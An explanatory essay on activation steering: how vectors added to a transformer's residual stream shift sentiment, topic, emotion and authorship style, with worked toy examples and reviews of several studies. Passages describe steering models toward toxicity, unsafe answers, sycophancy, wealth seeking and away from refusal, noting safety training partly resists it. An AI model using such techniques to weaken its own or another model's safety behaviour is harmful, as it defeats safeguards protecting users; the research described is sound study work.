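# Steering language models toward sentiment, topic and authorship style through their activations

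## What activations are, and what makes up an author's style

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it generates text. It leaves the model's trained parameters and the user's prompt unchanged. Researchers developed the method on attributes that have a name and often an opposite, such as positive and negative sentiment, and on topics such as weddings. An author's style is harder to steer toward because nobody has a complete list of what goes into it, it is usually specified by a handful of sample texts, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an imitation has captured it. Attempts to steer toward a style draw on the arithmetic inside a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) and on what linguists and statisticians know about how one person's writing differs from another's.

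### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a paragraph takes a hundred or so of these steps.

To get from input text to output probabilities, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The list starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a table and is the same wherever the token occurs. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list on its own. Attention is why "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".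 A token's activation at a given layer is the list the model computes for it there. *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, uses GPT-2-XL for its main experiments. That model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and each activation has 1,600 numbers.

For steering, the important fact is that layers add. A layer does not replace the list it receives; it computes another list of the same length and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

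activation after layer L = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its result back to it, which is how earlier layers affect later ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of information already in the total.

### Adding a vector

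Steering puts one more term into the sum. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a list as long as h, and α is the steering strength, a single number that multiplies it. With α at zero nothing happens, and a negative α pushes the other way. The later layers process h' just as they would have processed h, since nothing marks the added part as foreign.

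A model with two numbers per activation is enough to show the effect. Suppose we add the steering vector just before the last step, in which the model turns an activation into probabilities. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector for this step. The model multiplies that vector by the activation, number by number, and sums the products to get the token's score. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "lovely" with the vector (1, 0), "awful" with (0, 1) and "and" with (1, 1). The activation h = (1, 2) gives them scores of 1, 2 and 3. The steering vector v = (1, −1) points away from "awful" and toward "lovely".

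| α | h' | "lovely" | "awful" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | (5, −2) | 88% | under 1% | 12% |

At α = 1, the two adjectives have swapped probabilities and the probability of "and" is unchanged. At α = 4, "lovely" has most of the probability. The score of "and" is still the same, since v adds 1 to it and subtracts 1, but its probability has fallen from 67% to 12% because the score of "lovely" has grown so much. The model would now write "lovely" where the grammar calls for a conjunction. Real steering usually happens at a middle layer. The later layers do much more to h' than multiply it, so nobody can work out the result by hand, but stronger steering still produces more of the attribute and less coherent text.

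One way to obtain the vector v is to subtract one prompt's activations from another's. Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote that the other person was beautiful and that it wanted to be with them forever.

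### Attributes as directions

The usual explanation for why the difference between two prompts' activations should carry over to a third prompt is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent attributes of a text as directions in the space of possible activations. In the version that made the term popular, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the degrees to which each feature is present in the text, and W₁, W₂ and so on are the features' directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding condition on output for an attribute that a text either has or lacks, which is that adding a multiple of the attribute's direction to the activation makes the attribute more probable.

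These directions need not be at right angles. In small networks trained on artificial data, Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by making their directions nearly perpendicular. One active feature then looks like faint activity in others. They said it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, a push along one direction will also slightly change attributes it wasn't meant to affect.

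If the hypothesis holds for style, a habit such as a preference for short sentences should have a direction. Adding that direction should shorten sentences whether the text is about tax or dogs, and a larger α should shorten them further, at least up to a point. The style of an author with many habits should be a weighted sum of many directions, which an experimenter could combine to reproduce it.

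*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form already has counterexamples. For instance, transformers represent the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is so hard to refute that it is unhelpful, since a failure with one feature doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues also argue that finding a direction for one feature is not evidence that another feature has one, or that the same feature has one in a different model. Their table of tested features includes sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places, but no author's style. The good results with sentiment are therefore little more than a reason to try the same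 thing with style.

Their survey describes a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate an attribute from an activation. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had encoded the stones linearly, but by whose turn it was rather than by color. Similarly, people find it natural to describe writing in terms of "tone" and "syntax", but a language model may well divide it up in some other way.

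### Style, register, genre and topic

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms as different ways of looking at a text. A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation or news reporting, and its typical features occur because they serve a purpose in that situation. Conversation has many questions and many uses of "I" and "you" because two people are talking to each other. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Style, like register, concerns features that recur throughout a text, but these features reflect aesthetic preferences, not the situation, and are associated with particular authors or periods.

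Registers seldom have unique features. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Statistical work on authorship shows that the same is true of authors.

Here, authorship style means the habits of writing that mark a text as one person's, apart from its topic, or what the text is about. This is a little wider than Biber and Conrad's definition because it includes habits the writer has never noticed and has no aesthetic view on. Topic is not separate from register, since the University of Bamberg's *Register* page lists it among the situational differences that influence which register a speaker chooses. Somebody's forum posts about bicycle repair contain that person's habits, the forum's conventions and a lot of words about chains and brakes, without labels to distinguish them.

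The habits themselves sit at several levels. Take the sentence "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much."

- New words, same construction: "The panel binned the scheme because it cost a packet."
- New construction, nearly the same words: "The committee, finding that the plan cost too much, rejected it."
- New way of leading the reader through it: "What could the committee do? The plan cost too much. The committee rejected it."

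The first change is lexical, the second is syntactic, and the third is a matter of discourse, meaning how a writer orders and presents information across sentences. Each can occur with or without the others. For example, "The panel, finding that the scheme cost a packet, binned it" has the new words and the new construction but leaves the discourse unchanged. If each change is either present or absent, the three give eight ways of writing the sentence, but real habits come in degrees, and there are many more of them. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) lists lexical choice, sentence rhythm, rhetorical organisation and perspective, and notes that none of these reduces to a single attribute like formality.

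### Recognising an author by counting

Stylometry, the statistical study of style, has long dealt with this multiplicity. Its best-known case is the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote under the name Publius to win support for the new American constitution. New York newspapers published them in 1787 and 1788. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them.

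Sentence length does not distinguish Hamilton from Madison. In the essays of known authorship, Time reported, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Subject matter does not help either. Frederick Mosteller, one of the two statisticians who took up the problem, told The Harvard Crimson that "contextual" words such as "war", "army" and "executive" were no good for telling the authors apart. Mosteller and Wallace had more success comparing how often each man used 30 words, most of them too ordinary for a reader to notice ("by", "of", "to", "also", "upon"). On that evidence they concluded in 1963 that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays.

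Dull words can settle a question of authorship because many weak pieces of evidence can combine into strong evidence. Suppose each of 30 words favours one author by odds of only 3 to 2, too weak to be convincing alone, and that 20 favour Madison and 10 favour Hamilton. If the words are independent, their odds multiply. The 10 words for Hamilton cancel 10 of those for Madison, and the remaining 10 give odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, in Madison's favour. Real words are not fully independent and some count for more than others, so an actual analysis needs more care.

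John Burrows's Delta, which dates from 2002, is a simpler tool for the same purpose. It takes the most frequent words in a collection and converts each word's frequency in a text into a z-score: the distance from the collection's average, in standard deviations. Delta is then, as *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines it, the mean of the absolute differences between two sets of z-scores. The author with the smallest Delta from the unsigned text is the likeliest. With invented figures for three words:

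| Word | Unsigned text | Author A | Author B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upon | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| by | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| to | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mean (Delta) | | | | 1.17 | 0.37 |

"To" on its own would give the text to A. The three together give it to B.

This is mildly encouraging for steering. In the toy model above, one addition changed the scores of several tokens at once, and in a full model it changes the scores of tens of thousands. A single vector could therefore carry many slight preferences for one word over another, which is much of what Mosteller, Wallace and Burrows were counting. But increasing α would strengthen all these preferences in fixed proportion. Word frequencies are also easier to reproduce than habits such as opening with a question or keeping the verdict for the end, because those habits depend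 on position in the text, and a constant push toward certain tokens is the same at every position.

### Why style is harder than sentiment

All the methods researchers have tried face three difficulties. One is that style has many dimensions. Tran and colleagues argue that if all of an author's habits are combined into one vector, signals from different habits can cancel one another, but keeping the habits separate means finding a way to recombine them.

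Style also comes as examples rather than as a label. Turner and colleagues could steer toward love by typing "Love" and "Hate", but no word names the style of a private person with a few dozen emails, and that style has no opposite to subtract. An experimenter has to choose a contrast, such as other people's emails or a bland paraphrase of the same ones. The choice matters because the vector will contain every way in which the two sets of texts differ. If the contrast is newspaper articles, most of the vector may reflect the register of email rather than the person's style.

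Topic is also hard to separate from style, because authors tend to write about their own subjects. A vector computed from a gardener's blog is likely to capture gardening as well as the gardener's style. Mosteller could remove topical words such as "war" and "army" from his list. Topic can't be removed from an activation this way, because no single one of its 1,600 or more numbers represents gardening.

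### Rewriting and generating

"Writing in an author's style" can mean either of two tasks. The first is rewriting, which researchers call authorship style transfer. The model receives a source text and an exemplar, which is a sample of the target author's writing, and has to produce a version that keeps the meaning of the source and matches the style of the exemplar. Tran and colleagues work on this task, keeping the model's parameters fixed and using no source texts paired with correct rewrites. The second task is generation, in which the model receives only a prompt or a subject and composes something new as the author might have.

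Rewriting is easier to check than generating new text because an evaluator can compare the result's meaning with the source. If compost turns up in a rewritten email about invoices, it is clearly an error. A newly generated text has no such reference, so writing about the author's favourite subject can be mistaken for writing in the author's style. Generation also demands more in one respect, since the model has to select and order the content, which a source text would largely have settled.

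The most common reason for wanting either is personalised writing, such as a drafting assistant whose emails sound like the person who sends them. Others want to hide their own style. A whistleblower whose employer has years of their memos on file could be identified by function-word counts, and could rewrite a statement in somebody else's style before releasing it. A forger could use the same tool. Researchers also want to find out what models represent. If adding a vector reliably makes a model write like a given person, on subjects that person never wrote about, then the vector captures something the model uses to produce style. This is stronger evidence than a probe that only detects the author. Sentiment and topic were the first attributes tested this way, and they are much easier to score than style.

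## Steering toward one attribute, such as sentiment or topic

### Three ways to obtain a vector

The first steering vectors came from optimisation. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters kept a model's parameters fixed and searched for a vector that would make the model write one particular sentence from an empty prompt. For a sentence with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the best vector z is the one that maximises

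log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁, z)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole sentence with z added to its activations. The idea was that the network already contains the information it needs to produce the sentence. To turn a negative sentence from a Yelp restaurant review into a positive one, they first found the vector that reproduces it. They then added a multiple of the difference between the average vector for positive sentences and the average vector for negative ones.

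Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* that this method is slow and inflexible. The experimenter has to run a separate search for every sentence, including the one they want to change, and has to know that sentence's style. Each difference also leads from one particular style to another, so six emotions would need 6 × 5 = 30 differences.

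Activation Addition needs no search. It runs the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", then subtracts one set of activations from the other. The two words also differ in spelling, in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them, so a single subtraction keeps those differences along with the difference in sentiment.

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues dealt with this by averaging, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, uses many contrastive pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the target attribute and as little as possible in anything else. If a(x) is the activation for text x at the chosen layer, and each of N pairs has a positive text x⁺ and a negative text x⁻, the vector is

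v = (1/N) × the sum over all pairs of [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

Suppose activations have two numbers, and three pairs of positive and negative texts, about a film, a train and a hotel, give the differences (2.0, 1.5), (1.8, −1.2) and (2.2, −0.3). The mean is (2.0, 0). The first number differs in the same way in every pair, so averaging preserves it, while the chance differences in the second cancel out. Averaging also preserves any unrelated difference that is consistent across pairs, so if the positive text is always the longer one, the vector will reflect length as well as sentiment.

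Averaging the differences gives the same result as averaging each side separately and subtracting one average from the other, which is why the method is generally called difference in means. The arithmetic therefore doesn't require pairs, but pairs are useful because they keep the two sides alike in other respects.

### Style vectors for sentiment, emotion and Shakespeare

Konen and colleagues applied the difference in means to collections of labelled text. At a given layer, their vector for a style is the mean activation over texts in that style minus the mean over texts in all the other styles. Six emotions therefore need six vectors, and the experimenter doesn't have to know what style the model would otherwise have used. For comparison, they also applied the formula to sentence vectors optimised as in Subramani and colleagues' work, instead of recorded activations.

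The base model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. The styles came from three datasets.

| Dataset | Styles | Texts | Optimised vectors obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | positive and negative restaurant reviews | 542,000 | 470 |
| GoEmotions | six emotions in Reddit comments | 5,000 | 89 |
| Shakespeare | original lines and modern translations | 18,395 of each | 491 |

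The last column is so short because optimisation was slow. Even when limited to three layers and texts of at most 50 characters, it took 150 hours each on Yelp and Shakespeare and about 100 hours on GoEmotions. Recording activations for every text took at most 8 hours per dataset.

Before steering, Konen and colleagues checked whether the activations contained the style. They trained simple classifiers on the activations and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random text with the attribute above a random text without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For Yelp sentiment, the AUC was at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards and almost perfect at layers 18 to 20, which they later used for steering. The best AUC was 0.96 for Shakespeare and about 0.90 for GoEmotions. Optimised vectors did worse on Shakespeare, at 0.8. On GoEmotions they scored 0.82, compared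 with 0.74 for activations from the same 89 comments, but with so few examples the difference may be due to chance.

Konen and colleagues note that a successful classifier doesn't prove that adding the vector will change what the model writes. They tested for this effect with 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They used VADER, which scores sentiment from a word list, to rate the answers steered with Yelp vectors, and a neural emotion classifier to rate those steered with GoEmotions vectors.

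On subjective prompts, steering moved the scores in the intended direction. The shift was larger toward positive than toward negative, and larger with recorded activations than with optimised vectors. On factual prompts the scores hardly moved. This is reassuring when accuracy matters, but it also shows that a vector's effect depends on how much freedom the prompt leaves. As a baseline, the researchers added "Write the answer in a positive manner" to the prompt, or the equivalent for another style. This barely affected sentiment but had a much stronger effect on emotions.

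Incoherent outputs can still get high classifier scores. By the classifier's measure, optimised emotion vectors worked for every emotion except disgust and surprise, but at strengths of 0.75 and above most of the outputs were no longer sentences. Asked to describe a fictional character, the model steered toward sadness wrote that Ms. Grey was an elderly woman with a "sadly sadly sadly". A sadness classifier will give this a high score. Recorded activations were more stable, although they too produced nonsense at high strength.

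Vectors computed from Yelp reviews also steered the model toward writing about food. When steered toward positive sentiment, it described a day in the life of a 1980 family as a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a dinner with a variety of flavours. This is a little surprising, because the positive and negative texts are both restaurant reviews, so subtracting one set from the other should have removed the shared topic. One possible explanation is that happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service. The two sets would then differ systematically in topic, and averaging would not remove that difference.

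Shakespeare is the closest of the three to an author's style. It also has the best contrast, because each original line is paired with a modern translation of the same meaning. The evidence that steering worked is a single example. Asked to define happiness, the steered model wrote of a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow", then of "mischievous fancies" and the blessedness of which the soul partakes. Konen and colleagues rightly call this more flowery and antiquated, but it reads more like a sermon than a play, and they report no classifier score for Shakespearean output. The contrast with modern English also captures features that Shakespeare shared with other writers of his time. To isolate his own habits, an experimenter would have to subtract activations for text by a contemporary such as Marlowe or Jonson.

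### What human readers noticed

Most of the same group later asked people to judge steered text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) switched to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and added vectors at every layer instead of three, so their steering strengths are not comparable with those above. They built vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 GoEmotions comments and generated answers to 19 prompts at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

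They recruited 227 native English speakers and kept the 190 who passed a test of recognising emotion in text and didn't rush. Each participant read the 48 answers to one prompt (six emotions at eight strengths) and rated each for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7. Ten people rated every text. The mean ratings for the emotion that the vector was meant to produce were:

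| Target emotion | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |

Steering toward surprise did not raise surprise ratings, which fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at full strength. The dataset had seven times as many comments expressing surprise as fear, so a shortage of examples was not the reason.

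Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, since comprehensibility stays close to its unsteered level up to that point. When steering toward disgust, comprehensibility was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15 and 2.77 at 0.35. But at 0.15 the emotion ratings had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points out of 7. Most of the effect on disgust and fear came at higher strengths, where the text was getting harder to follow. The effect sizes in the abstract (0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear) measure the effect of the choice of target emotion. The effect sizes for steering strength are smaller, at 0.291 and 0.113.

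To compare an automatic classifier with the readers, the researchers correlated the average human rating for each emotion with the average classifier score across the eight strengths. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. Human ratings and classifier scores therefore usually rise together, which is useful for choosing a strength. But each correlation compares eight pairs of averages, so it doesn't show that the classifier can judge an individual text. When the target was anger, the classifier's anger score reached only about 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5. Readers also noticed more disgust and sadness, but they noticed the anger as well.

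Individual raters often disagreed. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, single raters scored between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering. The average of ten raters was much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87. Evaluations of authorship style would probably be very noisy with only one or two raters per text, since most readers are less familiar with style than with anger.

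In Diallo and colleagues' examples, steering changes the content of an answer as well as its style, although they compare style to a filter that leaves the facts unchanged. The unsteered answer about a 1980s family has a father with an office job, spaghetti and meatballs for dinner and an evening of television. When steered toward anger at 0.2, the model instead describes children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother who has no washing machine. Steering added reasons for anger, which may be welcome in a story but would be an error in a rewriting task.

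### Topic, sentiment and readability in summaries

Invented facts are easier to catch in a summary because, like a rewrite, it can be checked against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used CAA vectors for sentiment, toxicity and readability, and built each vector from 100 contrastive pairs written by another language model.

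The researchers needed a different contrast for topic, because "economic growth" has no opposite. The news dataset has 50 topics, each with a short description. To build a vector for one topic, they paired its description with each of the other 49 and averaged the differences. This is the same approach as subtracting all other styles, and it would work equally well for one author among fifty.

The table gives mean scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles. The topic score measures how much of the topic's vocabulary appears, and sentiment runs from −1 to 1. Reading level is a US school grade, which positive steering should lower.

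| Attribute | α = −2 | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries across model families. Toxicity stayed near zero until the steering strength reached about 2, when the text broke down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training, which teaches models not to write toxic text. Steering toward toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment did not make them toxic.

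Topic steering had little effect at a strength of 1 and a larger one at 2, where text quality drops. In a check with readability steering, a language model acting as judge rated fluency at 0.98 out of 1 without steering, 0.93 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at 2. Faithfulness to the source fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and then 0.69. Some of the gain in topic may reflect this lower quality, since a summary that repeats the topic's words will score well on a measure that counts them.

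As steering grew stronger, the model first made up facts that suited the attribute, and then began to repeat itself. For an article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine after the crash of flight MH17, the smallest Llama model wrote without steering that people had criticised the airline on social media. At +1.5 on sentiment, it wrote that the airline had received praise for reassuring passengers. Larger models were less prone to this damage. Braun and colleagues also found that steering sentiment led to far more invention than steering readability. This is encouraging for authorship, because many of an author's habits, like readability, can change without changing the facts.

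Steering controlled small models better than prompting did. In large models the two were about equal, and prompting did almost no harm to quality at any size. Combining them gave the strongest control. With Gemma 12B, moving sentiment by half a point required a steering strength of about 1.5 alone, but only 0.5 with a prompt for the same change. Braun and colleagues also tried switching steering off for any token whose activation already lay further toward the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to quality but weakened control.

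### Why a detectable attribute can be hard to steer

Toxicity and sentiment are both easy to detect in text, yet they responded very differently to steering. The toy model in the previous section can illustrate how an attribute can be easy to detect but hard to steer. If its activations had a third number that recorded whether the text is formal, and every token's vector had a zero in third place, a classifier could read formality off the activation perfectly. But adding to the third number would change no token's score, so steering would do nothing. In a real model, the information may not be completely cut off from the output, but later layers may make little use of it or may have learned during training to counteract it.

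*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering toward them, using hundreds of concepts and two Gemma 2 models. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was the best method for steering, and fine-tuning came second. Outputs were scored on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them meant zero overall. This largely explains why activation steering looks worse in *AxBench* than in the study by Braun and colleagues, who measured control and quality separately. They found that activation steering could match or exceed prompting on control but produced lower-quality text.

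Averages can also hide a lot of variation between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the same vector had very different effects on different inputs, and on some it had the opposite of the intended effect. An average shift of +0.4 could mean that every text moved by 0.4, or that 70% moved by +1 and 30% by −1. If a drafting assistant were steered toward its user's style, the user would notice the second case, because three emails in ten would sound less like them.

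### What multiple-choice tests measure

Much of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers measure how much a steering vector raises the probability of the intended answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a vector pushes the model toward the meaning of an answer or toward the letter that labels it.

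Their main test used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. On a boat, for example, it is expected for the chef to cook but taboo for the engineer. They showed models pairs of these scenarios with the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and took the difference in mean activations just before the answer. A vector from taboo to expected should steer the model toward "expected", but it might instead steer it toward the letter C, because "expected" was option C in every question used to build the vector. To test which it did, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters.

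The table shows how far steering shifted the preference between the two answers, measured first by their original letters and then by their meaning. The figures are differences in log-probability, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| A, B and C stand for | Shift by original letter | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
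| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the original arrangement, the shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100, but this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. When the letters changed, the vector's effect depended mostly on the letter. In two of the five new arrangements, the vector moved the model away from the intended meaning.

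Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector that caused the letter effect. They found the directions in which a small change to the activation most affects the choice between letters, and split the vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, produced 1.0%. When they instead took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished.

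However, Qwen followed meaning more than letters in a further test that varied the symbols and the order of the options. On another dataset, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning in all five new arrangements. The researchers take this as evidence that what the vectors follow depends on the task, but they also steered three of the four models at a much earlier layer on this dataset. On NormBank, letters had no average advantage over meaning halfway through the models and gained one only in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

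Style vectors taken from ordinary prose can't pick up answer letters, though they can pick up a topic such as food. They still need tests on generated text, and the most relevant evidence is the last experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used the published CAA vectors for three behaviours in Llama 2 to generate 918 open-ended answers, which three language models rated from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180 answers, these ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores. The hallucination vector worked in both the multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on the ratings of open-ended ones (−0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, failed the multiple-choice test but raised the open-ended rating by 1.11 points. A researcher who relied on the multiple-choice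 scores would therefore have rejected the sycophancy vector and kept the refusal vector.

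## Steering toward several attributes at once

A drafting assistant may have to write an email that sounds both concise and expert, and an author's style involves many more than two attributes. The simplest approach is to compute a vector for each attribute and add them all. Whether this works depends first on the angles between the vectors.

### How directions interfere

Take two steering vectors u and v, each of length 1. Their cosine c is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It equals the dot product u · v, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Adding both vectors to an activation moves it along u by

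(u + v) · u = 1 + c

and along v by the same amount. At a cosine of −0.5, each attribute gets a push of only 0.5, half of what it would get alone. At +0.5 each gets 1.5, which may be too much.

A larger steering strength can make up for the loss. To get a full push along both directions, each vector needs a strength of 1/(1 + c), where c is the cosine between them, and their sum then has a length of √(2/(1 + c)). This length is 1.4 for perpendicular vectors, 2 at a cosine of −0.5 and 4.5 at −0.9. Adding a longer vector damages the text more, so the model may stop writing coherent sentences before two opposed attributes both appear.

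Real vectors also differ in length. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. At layer 14, the directions for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of +0.46. In a separate set of personality traits, vector lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7 and 1.4 at layer 14, and the longest vector belonged to different traits at different layers. If two vectors had a cosine of −0.45 and lengths of 1 and 2.8, adding them would move the activation along the shorter one by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26. If the shorter vector were the one for a concise tone, the model would become slightly less concise instead of more. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this, but the experimenter still has to choose a strength for each, and every choice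 changes the effect of the others.

### Merging vectors or spreading them across layers

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, an early test, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) used CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: opposition to immigration, agreeableness, political sycophancy, wealth seeking and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They measured how often the model's answers to two-option questions matched each behaviour. One myopia question asked the model to choose between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 a month later.

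Four of the five vectors worked in both directions when used alone, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect. The researchers then merged all five by summing or averaging them, with or without the strengths that had worked best individually. They either added or subtracted the result, which made eight variants. Only myopia still responded substantially in the intended direction, though one subtracted variant raised its score instead of lowering it. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the score for opposition to immigration, and subtracting it raised that score. Some variants made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

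Averaging explains part of the weakness, because it adds each vector at only a fifth of its strength, but it can't explain effects in the wrong direction. Longer or opposed vectors could have outweighed the immigration vector, as in the −0.26 example, but van der Weij and colleagues don't report the cosines between the vectors that would settle this.

Injecting each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as strongly as they had individually, but agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. At strengths of −1 and +1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. The improvement from using separate layers is a little surprising, because what is added to the residual stream tends to stay there, so by layer 16 the activation contains all five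 vectors anyway. One difference is that most of the vectors have passed through at least one layer before the next is added. The comparison also favours separate layers, since the researchers tried 81 overall strengths for that method but only the eight merged variants. All of these scores come from one-token answers, which don't show whether a paragraph can express two behaviours at once.

### Adjusting strength as the text unfolds

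Two steering vectors can't interfere at a token where one of them has a strength near zero. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) use this by resetting each attribute's strength at every token. They steered Mistral 7B toward a language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese), toward safe or unsafe answers, and toward formal or informal writing. Their vectors are differences in mean activations from 30 pairs of prompts, each with four worked examples.

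They first tried simple schedules for the steering strength. Steering only the first token often failed. When the model was steered toward Italian and asked in English to name two types of desert biomes, it began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then carried on in English with "Due to the arid climate". A constant strength of 1 produced a proper Italian answer, while a strength of 4 produced Italian words that made no sense. Reducing the strength steadily to zero did less damage than keeping it constant, but the best starting value differed between attributes. A strength of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese and unsafe answers needed more.

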